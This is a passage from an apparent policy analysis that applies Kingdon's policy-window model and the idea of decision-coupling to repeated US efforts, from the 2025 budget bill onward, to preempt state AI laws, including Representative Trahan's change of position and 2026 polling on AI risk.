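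No text of that bill had appeared by mid-September, and by early December Congress still hadn't enacted a general preemption of state AI laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the Democrats' midterm victory could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

### Whether Thierer was waiting for a window

The 2025 budget bill fits Kingdon's account well. Thierer had access to committees and a finished proposal that he had promoted for a year. Republicans then won control of Congress and the White House, and a bill that needed no Democratic votes gave them a chance to enact the proposal. The opportunity was predictable, since a new majority was bound to write a budget, and it didn't depend on an AI disaster or court ruling.

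The later attempts fit Kingdon's account less well. Thierer kept arguing for his position and testified to the House Judiciary Committee that September. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025), by two legal scholars, also defended learning from experience before regulating. But Cruz, Obernolte and the White House now decided when to try again and what to offer. Kingdon's entrepreneurs wait for a window, but these politicians shopped for venues, moving from a budget bill to a defence bill, an executive order and then a stand-alone bill.

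Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer's idea of decision-coupling explains more, because the proposal reached the agenda easily but repeatedly failed to win a majority. Trahan's change of position shows how concessions could help win one. In May 2025 she agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers, but she opposed the moratorium because it would give Congress even less reason to write federal rules. A year later she was co-writing a bill that would preempt state laws and set federal rules.

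Too few others joined her in supporting the draft. On the day it came out, a group of House Democrats declined to support it in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *STATEMENT* (2026), and a safety group was already running advertisements against her position in Massachusetts. In a March 2026 NBC poll, cited in the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers*, 57 per cent of registered voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. A freeze on state laws alone would be hard to sell to those voters, so even its original supporters have a reason to offer federal safety rules in exchange.
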